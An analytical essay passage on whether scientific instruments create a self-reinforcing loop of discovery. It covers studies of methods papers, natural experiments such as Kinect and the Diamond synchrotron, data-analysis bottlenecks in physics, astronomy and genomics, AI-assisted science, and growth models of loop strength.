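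The researchers trained the program on ten pairs of journals, each made up of a methods journal and a general journal in the same field, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The program learned which words in titles and abstracts are typical of the methods journals, and identified the type of journal correctly for 93.9 percent of papers. This figure doesn't measure whether a reader would agree with its verdict on each paper. A large language model given the same task without examples was right only 57.6 percent of the time, little better than chance. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer their own program. But language models are usually good at telling what a paper is about, so the result may instead mean that the journal is a poor guide to whether a paper is a methods paper.

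Much of the rise happened between 1988 and 1991. Among the most cited 1 percent of papers, the share grew by 3.42 percentage points a year in that period, or about ten points in total, compared with 0.11 points a year before 1988. Krauss and colleagues attribute the jump to cheap personal computers, new statistical software, digital instruments and the beginnings of the World Wide Web. However, the web became public only in 1991, at the end of the jump, and papers usually describe work done a year or two before publication.

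The jump may instead come from a change in the database. Web of Science began to include abstracts routinely only around 1991, and a program that searches for words about methods will find more of them when there is an abstract to search. The researchers say that they excluded papers with missing information and that these made up less than 3 percent. If the share was also that low in the 1980s, the added abstracts don't explain the jump. They repeated the analysis with Scopus, but its coverage is good only from the mid-1990s, so it can't confirm the jump. The long rise is better supported, though the program may partly be measuring how scientists write, since words such as "algorithm" and "software" became more common in all kinds of papers.

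Methods papers made up between 30 and 50 percent of the papers at every citation level, including the least cited. The researchers see this as a sign that methods matter throughout science. It also means that proposing a new method does little to distinguish influential papers from ignored ones, which fits badly with the idea that new methods drive the best science.

### Failed tools and necessary tools

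The same numbers give a rough idea of how many new methods never lead to a famous discovery. Thirty percent of 3.1 million is more than 900,000 methods papers, and Krauss counts 149 Nobel prizes for methods or tools since 1901. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of those papers describe small refinements, but it shows how much a list of successes leaves out. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss accepts that many early methods are not useful enough to survive, and that "we only see methods that make it into publications". He still writes that the chance of new discoveries rises sharply once someone develops a major new tool. This is true almost by definition, since he chose his ten main tools because each had led to at least four later prizes.

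He answers the worry about prizes by using discoveries from textbooks as an independent check. When he added those made since 1901 to the Nobel list, the results were similar in every field except astronomy. This is useful evidence that the Nobel committees don't unusually favor tools. It doesn't correct for the omission of failures, though, because textbooks leave them out too.

It is harder to show that new instruments set the pace of discovery than to show that they are necessary for it. Krauss argues that the chance of a discovery is zero before the tool exists, and that the speed at which new fields open depends mainly on how fast people create tools. The first claim is often right. But the chance is also zero without trained scientists, salaries and a reason to look, and any of these can be what limits the pace. By 1884, eleven years before Röntgen found X-rays, Crookes and Gimingham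 had pumped tubes well below the pressure at which he found them. Lasers existed for more than thirty years before Hell and Wichmann's proposal. In both cases the tools were ready, but someone still had to notice something or ask the right question.

Showing that tools set the pace of discovery would require comparing periods or fields in which tools arrived quickly with others in which they arrived slowly, while funding and the number of scientists stayed the same. In *Science of science*, Krauss accepts that economic and social conditions shape science, but considers them often less direct and less important than methods. The blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026) raises the question of whether the things we never discover result from choices about which tools people build and who can use them. If budgets determine which tools exist, a count of tools partly measures funding.

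Reviews of the book are only starting to appear. Krauss's website lists one by Lutz Bornmann in *Scientometrics*, one by Batllori in *Metascience* titled "Methods as the hidden engine of science", and a favourable one by James Evans in *Nature*. Bornmann also co-wrote the study of methods papers, so his review is not an independent test of the theory.

### Counting the return link

Krauss's study of ten tools that led to many later prizes comes closest to counting returns. He found that each inventor was responding to the limits of an existing tool. The last column of the table is a judgement on whether the older tool was of the same kind, as the closed-link test requires.

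| Tool | What it improved on, according to Krauss | Same kind? |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction, 1912 | Earlier X-ray analysis | Yes |
| Ultracentrifuge, 1924 | Ultramicroscope | No |
| Modern statistics, 1925 | Earlier ways of analysing data | Yes, but not an instrument |
| Particle accelerator, 1929 | Linear accelerators | Yes |
| Electrophoresis, 1930 | Ultracentrifuge | Only if all separation methods are one kind |
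| Electron microscope, 1933 | Light microscope | Yes |
| Partition chromatography, 1941 | Earlier chromatography | Yes |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance, 1946 | Rabi's molecular beams | Yes |
| Maser, 1954 | Earlier sources of microwaves | Unclear |
| PCR (copying DNA), 1985 | Slow ways of copying and analysing DNA | Unclear |

Five of the ten instruments improved on an older one of the same kind. But a closed link also requires that the designers used knowledge gained with the older instrument. The electron microscope came out of work on oscillographs, and Max von Laue asked whether a crystal would make X-rays interfere, as a grating does with light. The accelerator, chromatography and magnetic resonance fit this requirement better. Rabi's beam experiments, for instance, had already shown that atomic nuclei flip in an oscillating magnetic field, and at what frequencies. So perhaps three of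 the ten pass, and ten tools chosen for their success are too few to generalise from. Krauss also included PCR in place of the particle detector, which nearly qualified, because he wanted a more recent example.

The study also dates each tool by its first version. Most of these first versions cost less than $1,000 in today's money, and Lawrence's first accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. Krauss notes that people have vastly improved all of the tools since. The science an instrument makes possible mostly contributes to these later improvements, after the instrument has been in use long enough for its builders to learn from it.

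A proper count of returns would therefore start from improvements rather than discoveries. A researcher could choose one kind of instrument, such as vacuum gauges, and take every device that set a record, along with the designs that failed. For each one, the researcher would use the designers' papers, patents and notebooks to list the main pieces of knowledge they relied on and where each came from. A second person should do the same independently, because cases like the triode gauge can reasonably be classified either way. The result would be the share of improvements that include a closed link. Von Hippel's 111 instrument innovations would be a good place to begin, since he already established who built most of them.

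Researchers should also count how many of the findings made with an instrument were used in a later design. For particle accelerators, that number would again depend on whether findings about beams are included.

A version based on citations would take less work and could be much larger. A program like the one Krauss and colleagues built could pick out papers that propose improvements to an instrument, then check how many of the papers they cite had used that instrument. These figures would need a baseline, such as how often other papers in the same field cite the same work. Some links would be missing. The gauge researchers of the 1930s, for example, could not cite what radio-tube engineers knew about soft X-rays, because they had not heard of it. Other knowledge is never published, such as a glassblower's sense of how a joint behaves when heated.

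Even a perfect count would not measure how strong the feedback loop is. Findings made with an instrument could lead to nine out of ten of its improvements, and the instrument might still improve slowly because each finding helped only a little. Measuring the size of the effect requires comparing researchers who had an instrument with similar researchers who did not.

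## What changes when researchers gain or lose a tool

Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator near Oxford that produces extremely bright X-rays for scientists, has contributed to more than 9,600 articles since it opened in 2007, according to its own report on its benefits. The figure doesn't show how many of these articles exist because of the machine. *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013) reports that, without Diamond, users said they would either have gone to a similar machine abroad, such as one in France, or have been unable to pursue their line of research. Only the articles that users couldn't have produced elsewhere are clearly a gain. Krauss's counts of discoveries have the same weakness. Comparing Diamond's users with other scientists wouldn't solve the problem, because expert panels decide who gets time on the machine and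 presumably pick the stronger proposals.

A natural experiment gets round this, as long as the outside event is unrelated to how good the affected researchers are. Suppose the affected researchers published T₁ papers a year before the event and T₂ after it, while similar researchers whom it didn't touch went from C₁ to C₂. The effect is then

(T₂/T₁) / (C₂/C₁) − 1

Dividing by the second ratio removes whatever changed for everyone, such as budgets or the number of journals. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the event. Researchers can check whether the paths matched before the event, but they cannot observe what would have happened without it.

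### A games accessory in the laboratory

On 4 November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people control games on its Xbox console by moving their bodies. Computer scientists had been trying for years to make machines follow movement in three dimensions. They either wrote complicated software to infer depth from ordinary cameras or paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a depth camera that still needed a lot of custom programming. Kinect did much of this work by itself. Microsoft at first opposed any modification, but a week after the launch Héctor Martín, a Spanish student, released a free program that let other devices use Kinect's data.

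Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared the output of computer scientists and electrical engineers in the four years before and after the launch. They matched the affected researchers with others who had a similar record of papers, co-authors and topics before 2011.

| Group | Papers a year, 2007–10 | Papers a year, 2011–14 | Change |
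|---|---|---|---|
| Already in motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 | +6% |
| Their matched controls | 1.21 | 1.15 | −5% |
| Newcomers to motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 | +57% |
| Their matched controls | 1.09 | 1.02 | −6% |

The formula above gives gains of about 11 percent for researchers already in motion sensing and about 67 percent for newcomers. After adjusting for career stage and differences between individuals and years, Furman and Teodoridis estimated gains of 9 and 65 percent. Researchers whose main skill Kinect had partly automated were no worse off, and they worked on about 8 percent more topics a year.

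The newcomers' gain is much less trustworthy than the 9 percent for researchers already in motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis define newcomers as people who first published on motion sensing after the launch, so they picked this group by what its members did afterwards. Suppose Kinect had no effect on anyone's output, and every paper after 2010 had a 5 percent chance of involving motion sensing. Someone who wrote ten papers in those four years would have a 40 percent chance of counting as a newcomer, and someone who wrote two would have a 10 percent chance. The newcomers would then look unusually productive. When Furman and Teodoridis leave out the motion-sensing papers, the newcomers' gain is still 36 percent, which they take as a sign that the tool helped with all of their work. But selecting productive people would also produce a gain in their other papers. The 9 percent doesn't have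 this problem because researchers already in motion sensing entered their group before the launch.

Furman and Teodoridis also note that Kinect's effect may not be due to automation alone, since it was also very cheap and heavily publicized. They think price was not the main cause, because rich and poorer universities both increased their most-cited work on motion sensing.

Florenta Teodoridis had already used the same event to study who works with whom. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, she found that the cheaper technology partly replaced motion-sensing specialists in research teams. It also led specialists from other areas to join teams through *generalists*, who have broader knowledge.

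Kinect came from outside motion-sensing research. Microsoft developed it to compete with Nintendo and Sony, and laboratories benefited without having asked for it.

### A synchrotron and its runner-up

Diamond is a *synchrotron light source*, a ring in which magnets make fast electrons wiggle so that they give off intense X-rays. Governments don't choose sites for these machines at random, so comparing places with and without one would be misleading. But Diamond had a runner-up site at Daresbury, near Manchester, where the British government had firm plans to build it next to the country's existing synchrotron. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that was paying part of the cost, preferred a site near Oxford, and the government chose that site in March 2000 after a heated debate in Parliament and the press.

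Helmers and Overman (2017) compared research near the two sites. In a summary for an LSE blog, they put the gain within 25 kilometres of Diamond at about 11 percent more articles over 2000–2010. Some of the additional articles did not use the machine, which they attribute to scientists learning from nearby colleagues.

The gain came mainly from an increase in the number of scientists near Diamond rather than in how much each one published. Helmers and Overman think these were mostly new scientists, not people who had moved from elsewhere. This result is discouraging for an instrument loop because additional staff are an outside input. But a count of papers would miss the improvement if a scientist used better X-rays to write one much better paper.

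The comparison with Daresbury is good but not perfect. Daresbury's old synchrotron closed in August 2008, so for part of the period Daresbury was losing a tool while Oxford was gaining one. If the closure reduced research around Daresbury, the 11 percent overstates what Diamond added. The Wellcome Trust preferred Oxford because of the university and the neutron source next door, and research there might have grown faster even without Diamond.

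### Laboratories that lost their equipment

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university estimated the cost at four million dollars, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any that hurt or killed people. They matched each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist at a comparable institution. After the disaster, the affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers, or 18 percent fewer when weighted by impact, and on average they had not recovered 20 years later. The number of top papers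 fell about twice as much as the number of ordinary ones.

Several checks suggest that the loss of equipment and materials caused the decline. There was hardly any effect on scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth, or on colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also looked for effects of job changes, departing staff and damaged reputations, and found none that could explain the decline.

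Scientists who had lost only things they could buy again recovered within about two years. The lasting damage came from losing *specialised capital*, meaning equipment and materials that scientists had made themselves for a particular line of research. This includes animal strains and specimen collections as well as instruments. The comparison between the two types of loss is weaker evidence than the overall 16 percent because, unlike the disaster, whether a laboratory had built its own equipment was not a matter of chance.

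Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the pattern with a small model. A scientist starts with generic equipment G₀, which goes out of date at a rate θ, so that after t years it is worth

G = G₀ e^(−θt)

A scientist spends a fraction i of their time using generic equipment to build specialised capital, which grows at the rate i × G. If, for illustration, generic equipment loses value at a rate θ of 10 percent a year, 14-year-old equipment is worth about a quarter of its original value, and replacing it after a fire makes it about four times as good. This fits the finding that scientists in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive. Scientists in older laboratories who lost specialised capital also recovered, and they changed research direction the most, apparently because their old tools had kept them on a topic with little left to discover.

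In the model, specialised capital grows at the rate i × G, which doesn't depend on how much of it a scientist already has. The model therefore assumes a loop strength of zero, so a scientist with excellent home-made instruments builds the next one no faster than a scientist with none. Baruffaldi and Gaessler did not set out to test this assumption. Their data show that self-made tools matter for later papers, but not whether they matter for later tools.

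Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied university departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing in the Second World War or lost scientists to Nazi dismissals. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital temporarily cut a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies), while losing 10 percent of its scientists caused a lasting cut of 0.2 standard deviations. The recovery from bombing can be consistent with the finding of lasting damage to scientists who lose their equipment, because a department can rebuild and hire new people even if those scientists never recover. Baruffaldi and Gaessler add that bombs destroyed a lot of generic and possibly outdated equipment, which is easiest to replace.

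In 1989 a fire killed about 400,000 mice at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States, the largest breeder of research mice, and many scientists could not get the strains they needed. Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler (2020) used the shortage as a natural experiment in *Fire and Mice* and found that the affected scientists did more exploratory work on topics new to them and relied less on their own earlier research. Losing a tool can therefore push researchers towards new topics, as gaining one did with Kinect.

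### Weaker evidence from large facilities and AI

Observational studies have no outside event to separate the effects of a tool from differences between the researchers who choose it and those who don't. They cover far more papers but are much weaker evidence of causation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, compared 310,086 papers from 88 large facilities, such as synchrotrons and neutron sources, with about three million other papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the research. The facility papers drew on a wider range of fields and combined sources in more unusual ways, especially outside physics. Comparing papers by the same scientist removes differences in talent, but not differences between projects, since a scientist may take their most unusual idea to the facility. The measure of novelty also depends on which journals a paper cites together.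 A biologist who uses a synchrotron will probably cite physics journals alongside biology ones, and the paper will look novel for that reason alone. This could explain why the difference was largest outside physics.

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, estimated how likely a paper is to introduce a new term that later papers reuse. The probability was about 5 percent for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8 percent for those that used one, and 16 percent for those that used both. They adjusted for authors' affiliations and earlier citations, but say they can't show that the tools caused the difference, because stronger researchers may adopt them earlier. New terms are also an awkward measure for AI, where researchers routinely name each new model.

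Hao and colleagues found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5 percent. The difference in output is far larger than any effect in the natural experiments, so much of it probably reflects which scientists adopt AI. The narrowing is compatible with the Kinect study, in which researchers took up more topics, because Furman and Teodoridis counted each researcher's topics, whereas Hao and colleagues measured the range that scientists cover together. A field can narrow even as each researcher in it broadens, if many of them add the same popular topic.

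### Why these studies miss the return link

Difference-in-differences measures how much one group gained compared with another, not how much science gained in total. The estimate is too low if the comparison group also learns from the new papers, and too high if the two groups compete for the same grants or conference places.

The studies of Kinect and Diamond also stop about four years after the tool arrived. In the case histories, findings often took much longer to lead to better instruments. The physics behind the turbomolecular pump was known about 45 years before the pump was built, and vacuum gauges gave false readings for about thirty years before anyone redesigned them. A four-year study would have missed both improvements.

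A longer study still wouldn't find a return to the instrument if it counted only papers. Furman and Teodoridis showed that motion-sensing research expanded, but didn't look at whether it produced better motion sensors. Helmers and Overman measured articles produced near Diamond, not improvements to synchrotrons. To measure the return, researchers would have to use the same kind of outside event and track the instrument's performance, holding budgets and staff as constant as possible.

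AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would be a good subject for such a study. It learned from structures that biologists had worked out with X-rays and other methods, and biologists now use its predictions to help interpret new measurements. If methods for finding protein structures count as one kind of instrument, this could be a loop in which predictions speed up measurements and the new structures train a better program. Researchers could compare proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, before and after its public release in July 2021. AlphaFold could also slow the loop, because biologists may stop measuring the proteins it already predicts well, which would leave the next version with less to learn from.

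## Operating records: data that outgrew human analysis

Natural experiments show how much a tool adds to researchers' output, but not where their work gets stuck. Some laboratories' own records of staff, photographs and data rates do show this. Research with an instrument usually goes through several stages. The instrument collects data, people or computers pick out and measure the interesting parts, and someone checks the result. If these stages can handle c₁, c₂ and c₃ cases a year, the number of finished results a year is at most

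min(c₁, c₂, c₃)

The stage with the smallest capacity is the limiting step. Speeding up the others gains nothing until somebody speeds up that one.

### An hour of work for every event

A *bubble chamber* holds liquid hydrogen that is hot enough to boil but hasn't yet. Charged particles from an accelerator leave trails of bubbles in it, a magnetic field bends the trails, and cameras photograph them from several angles. Physicists work out each particle's momentum from how sharply its track curves. In 1959, Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley started up a 72-inch chamber that took a set of photographs every 12 seconds.

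In 1960, a technician at Berkeley spent 30 minutes searching bubble chamber film for each *event*, or collision of interest, according to Grasselli's *Automatic Scanning and Measuring of Bubble Chamber Photographs*. A physicist or an experienced scanner then took about 15 minutes to classify and sketch the event, and an operator took another 10 to trace its tracks with a measuring projector. The computer needed one minute. Berkeley could process 20,000 events a year this way, while the chamber could supply at least a million. Rosenfeld's *Digital Computer Analysis of Data from Hydrogen Bubble Chambers at Berkeley* reports that a typical month of running gave about 10,000 events to measure. At nearly an hour each, that is almost five years' work for one person.

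Alvarez had expected this, so when he asked the government for money to build the chamber in 1955, he included a design for a measuring machine. He did so because the groups he knew that used older cloud chambers measured only one or two events a day. Alvarez (1966) recalls in *Round-Table Discussion on Bubble Chambers* that his group at first processed more events by hiring more people and building more machines. He reckoned that reaching a million events a year this way would have taken around 1,000 employees. The telephone company had turned to automatic dialling after calculating that if everyone owned a telephone, about half of all women would have to work as operators.

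Alvarez's equivalent was the Spiral Reader, a computer-controlled machine that measured all the tracks from a collision in a few seconds. By 1966 a single operator had often measured more than 150 events an hour with it. The group as a whole still processed only 5 events per employee-hour, because most of the staff were scanning film, supervising or keeping the work organised. At a typical 100 events per operator-hour, measuring took about 5 percent of the staff's time. Alvarez nevertheless estimated that making measurement 10 percent faster would raise the group's output by 8 or 9 percent. This is possible only while the rest of the staff can handle more events in the same hours. He was already moving some people from measuring to scanning, so scanning was probably about to become the limiting step.

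Ballam and Watt (1977), in *Hybrid Bubble Chamber Systems*, wrote that one of the two main reasons for the decline of bubble chambers was that analysis had turned out ten times slower than first promised. Institutions that could jointly measure two million events a year would have needed more than ten years to measure the events from one of the large experiments that physicists by then wanted.

Physicists responded by taking fewer pictures. They placed electronic detectors around the chamber and flashed the camera lights only when the detectors registered a promising collision. Ballam and Watt advised setting this *trigger* so that a group could analyze its film within about a year. By 1973 one fast chamber at Stanford had pulsed 85 million times but taken only 4.6 million pictures (Watt, *A Report on Fast Cycling Bubble Chambers at SLAC*, 1973).

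### What a trigger throws away

In the LHC, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. The full record of one crossing is about a megabyte, so keeping them all would require storing 40 terabytes a second. At CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, custom electronics make a first selection of crossings within about four microseconds, and a farm of computers then examines those crossings more closely. The rates in the table come from CERN's *The CMS Trigger System for Run 3* and apply to 2022 and 2023.

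| Stage | Events per second | Share of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 40,000,000 | All |
| Kept by the electronics | 100,000–110,000 | 1 in about 400 |
| Kept by the computers and processed promptly | 2,600 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Stored to process later | 3,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Stored in a much reduced form | 22,000–30,000 | 1 in 1,300–1,800 |

CMS can keep only as many events as its computers can process and its disks can write, so it sets some events aside until computers are free and keeps others only as summaries of about 7 kilobytes each.

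Most of the rejected crossings contain ordinary collisions that physicists already understand. But the electronics check for several hundred patterns chosen in advance, and an event they reject can never be recovered, as Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. Triggers designed for one process are poor at catching anything else. More general triggers must require high momentum to keep the rate down, so they lose low-energy events, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025).

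Some theories predict heavy particles that travel for a while before they decay, so their debris reaches the detector a nanosecond or more late. Triggers that CMS introduced for its current run catch about ten times as many of these events as the older ones would have, so if such particles exist, the older triggers discarded most of the events they produced.

A trigger can also limit the gains from improving the accelerator. The hardware trigger at LHCb, a smaller LHC detector, tended to saturate for many kinds of decay when the LHC delivered more collisions, according to CERN Courier's *The triggering of tomorrow* (2025). LHCb has since replaced it with software on graphics processors, which reads out 30 million crossings a second and saves about 20,000.

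To catch things that nobody has thought of, CMS has installed two *anomaly detection* programs in its fast electronics. One of them, AXOL1TL, is a neural network that compresses the description of a collision into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learned from randomly chosen collisions, so it rebuilds ordinary ones well and strange ones badly. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, gives the score in the 2025 version as

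Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the xᵢ are the measured values and the xᵢ′ the rebuilt ones. The two programs kept more than four billion events in 2024, which CMS has yet to search for new particles.

Vami also reports on a search of collisions from 2016 to 2018 with five anomaly-detection methods. None found a significant excess, and in tests with simulated signals all five were less sensitive than a search designed for the specific signal. Anomaly detection assumes that new physics will look different from ordinary collisions. *DECADE* (2025) reports that the anomaly triggers at CMS and ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, generally recognise heavy particles better than light ones, so they still have some of the blind spot they were meant to remove. ATLAS has also had trouble reaching a useful rate. Its program keeps one event every ten seconds after both trigger stages, against a target of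 ten a second.

### Volunteers and seven million alerts

Astronomers had a similar backlog in the 2000s. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed about a million galaxies, and astronomers wanted to know which were spirals. Kevin Schawinski, a student at Oxford, sorted 50,000 by eye in a week. In July 2007 he, Chris Lintott and their colleagues put the pictures online as Galaxy Zoo and asked the public to help. In the first year, more than 100,000 volunteers made over 50 million classifications, or more than 50 for each galaxy.

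Collecting many votes reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. The volunteers reported more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals. A real excess would have meant that the universe has a preferred direction. But they still reported too many anticlockwise spirals when the organisers showed them mirror images of the galaxies, so the imbalance came from the volunteers.

Volunteers also noticed things that nobody had asked about. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, pointed out a strange glowing cloud beside one galaxy. The cloud was gas lit up by the galaxy's centre, which had since faded. A program that only sorted galaxies into the categories on the form would have missed it.

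Neural networks trained on the volunteers' votes classified about nine galaxies in ten the same way the volunteers did, but they can also copy the volunteers' mistakes. Distant galaxies look small and blurred, so people often miss their spiral arms, and a network trained on the raw votes will miss them too.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began a ten-year survey of the southern sky in June 2026, produces far more data than the Sloan survey did. According to Astronomy's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins its Legacy Survey of Space and Time* (2026), its camera takes a picture about every 40 seconds and collects around 10 terabytes a night. Software compares each picture with earlier ones of the same patch of sky and issues an *alert* for anything that has moved, brightened or dimmed, up to 7 million a night. In 1966, Alvarez gave this kind of task as an example of work best left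 to people. Astronomers had found Pluto by switching back and forth between two photographs until they saw one dot move, and he hoped that nobody would replace this with a tedious and expensive comparison of star lists by computer. Rubin found more than 11,000 new asteroids in six weeks of early operations.

If a person needed ten seconds to look at each alert, seven million alerts would take about 19,400 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 2,430 people every night. Even the 800,000 alerts that Rubin issued on the first night, 24 February 2026 (Stanford University, 2026), would have needed 278 people.

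Programs such as Lasair, a British system described in Rubin UK's *Lasair ingests 800,000 Rubin alerts as public alerts stream begins* (2026), therefore filter the stream for astronomers. But even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than astronomers can check. Suppose that 100 of a night's alerts are of some rare kind, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Astronomers would receive 99 real events and about 7,000 false ones. Confirming an event often takes a spectrum from another telescope, and a telescope that can take 20 a night would need almost a year to check them all.

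The telescope can also become the limiting step again. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports that a repair to the camera's cooling system closed the telescope for eleven nights, leaving two hours of exposures that week. The software found 23,301 good detections in the 17 images it processed promptly, or about 1,400 per image. At that rate, a ten-hour night of about 900 images would give about 1.2 million detections. Rubin may be well short of seven million alerts a night, although 17 images are a small sample.

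### Cheap genomes, slow interpretation

Sequencing a human genome, or reading the order of its three billion pairs of chemical units, cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the mid-2010s. The cost of interpreting a genome has not fallen nearly as fast. A person's genome differs from the standard reference in four to five million places, nearly all of them harmless. Software can discard most of these variants, but a specialist has to read the evidence on the rest.

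In 2014 Frederick Dewey and colleagues at Stanford reported how long specialists took to assess genetic variants in the genomes of twelve volunteers. Each volunteer had 90 to 127 variants worth checking, and the median time per variant was 54 minutes. At that rate, a hundred variants would take around 90 hours and cost $4,500 at $50 an hour, several times as much as the sequencing. The specialists agreed only moderately with one another. They also downgraded 69 percent of the variants that databases listed as causing disease, so it was not safe to rely on the databases alone. Laboratories still report many variants as "of uncertain significance", and some remain so for years.

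Machine learning now does part of the sorting. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, predicts whether changing a single building block of a protein is likely to be harmful. It classified 89 percent of the 71 million possible changes, using thresholds at which about 90 percent of its classifications of known variants were correct. If it does equally well on the others, about one classification in ten is wrong. That error rate is too high to justify a decision such as surgery, so laboratories treat a prediction as one piece of evidence and still look for patients or experiments that confirm it.

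### When ideas become cheap

AI systems are now speeding up an earlier stage of research, in which scientists decide what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with the company's researchers, argues that the limiting step is therefore becoming *validation*, or finding out whether an idea is true. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians still have to understand it, and one researcher expects "proof indigestion". Most other fields need physical tests, and automated laboratories can't make cells grow faster. The company sells AI systems and has an interest in saying they produce a flood of good ideas, but in making this argument it also admits that they don't yet speed up much of science.

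The geneticist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinks the problem is wider than experiments. Grants take 12 to 18 months, recruiting patients takes years, and permission to use protected genomic data takes many months. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a task takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

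1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If reading papers and generating hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by just under 5 percent. Blekhman's example is Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company's speed comes largely from having its own mouse facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

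The 5 percent is Blekhman's assumption, not a measurement, and Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps. An AI system could also help by choosing better candidates, so that scientists need fewer tests for each success. If one candidate in ten works, a team runs ten tests per success on average; if one in five works, it runs five. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz at Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, and two of the system's did. Five drugs are far too few to show a better success rate. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests measuring the improvement by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and seeing how much more often the top ones work.

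### What a narrow stage does to the loop

A better instrument speeds up discovery only as far as the slowest remaining stage allows, and an instrument loop needs finished findings to improve the instrument. Physicists could not, for example, use unscanned film to design a better accelerator. When analysis or validation is the limiting step, making the instrument one percent better produces hardly any more findings, so the loop strength drops towards zero until someone speeds up that step. Particle physics and astronomy relied heavily on outside computers and chips to do this. CMS's anomaly triggers are partly a closed link, because they were trained on the detector's own ordinary collisions to select which data to keep, but they too run on outside chips. If validation becomes the limiting step for AI-assisted science, the pace will depend on how quickly laboratories and clinics can expand.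 In AI R&D itself, the limiting step may be computing power or human judgement.

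## Growth models: when a feedback loop accelerates

An instrument loop that stalls at a limiting step has a loop strength near zero, and one without such a step may have a high one. To work out what a given loop strength leads to, economists use an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford University, published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. For an instrument it reads

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

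Here A is the performance level, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ is the loop strength. Economists call such exponents *elasticities*. If φ is 0.5, a one percent increase in A makes improvement 0.5 percent faster, with effort unchanged. The exponent λ plays the same role for effort.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = c · L^λ · A^(φ−1). With constant effort, everything depends on whether φ is below, at or above one. Take an instrument that starts out improving by 8 percent a year:

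| Loop strength φ | Level after 20 years (start = 1) | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.1% a year |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.4% a year |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8% a year |
| 1.5 | 25 | 40% a year |

When φ is below one, the instrument keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If φ is negative, each advance also makes the next one smaller in absolute terms. When φ is exactly one, the growth rate stays at 8 percent forever. When φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating on its own, and with φ at 1.5 the instrument's level becomes infinite after 25 years. No real instrument can do that, so φ would have to fall at some point.

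Now let effort grow by 4 percent a year, with λ at 1 and φ at 0.5. Rising effort pushes the growth rate up by 4 percent a year, and the rising level pulls it down by half as much as the level itself grows. The two cancel when the level grows by 8 percent a year. If growth is slower than that, the push wins and growth speeds up, and if it is faster, the pull wins. Growth therefore settles at

g = λ · g_L / (1 − φ)

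where g_L is the growth rate of effort. The same steady 8 percent would result from no loop at all and effort growing by 8 percent a year, or from a φ of 0.9 and effort growing by 0.8 percent. The straight line on the Livingston chart therefore doesn't rule out a weak loop.

### Estimating loop strength for a clock or an accelerator

Solving the last formula for the loop strength gives φ = 1 − λ·g_L/g. Atomic clocks became about 26 percent more accurate each year from 1955 to 1995. With λ at 1, their loop strength would be 0.8 if research effort grew by 5 percent a year, 0.6 if it grew by 10 percent, and only 0.2 if it grew by 20 percent. Estimating the loop strength therefore requires data on research effort, which are harder to get than the accuracy record. Research effort is the total that all laboratories spent on clock research each year, divided by a researcher's wage to give an equivalent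 number of researchers.

Even with both halves, the estimate would probably be too high. Glass fibre from Bell Laboratories made better clocks possible, but no clock budget included it, so its contribution is counted as part of the loop. A researcher would have to date the main outside inputs and estimate their contribution separately. Success also attracts money, so improvements in clocks may be increasing research effort as well as resulting from it.

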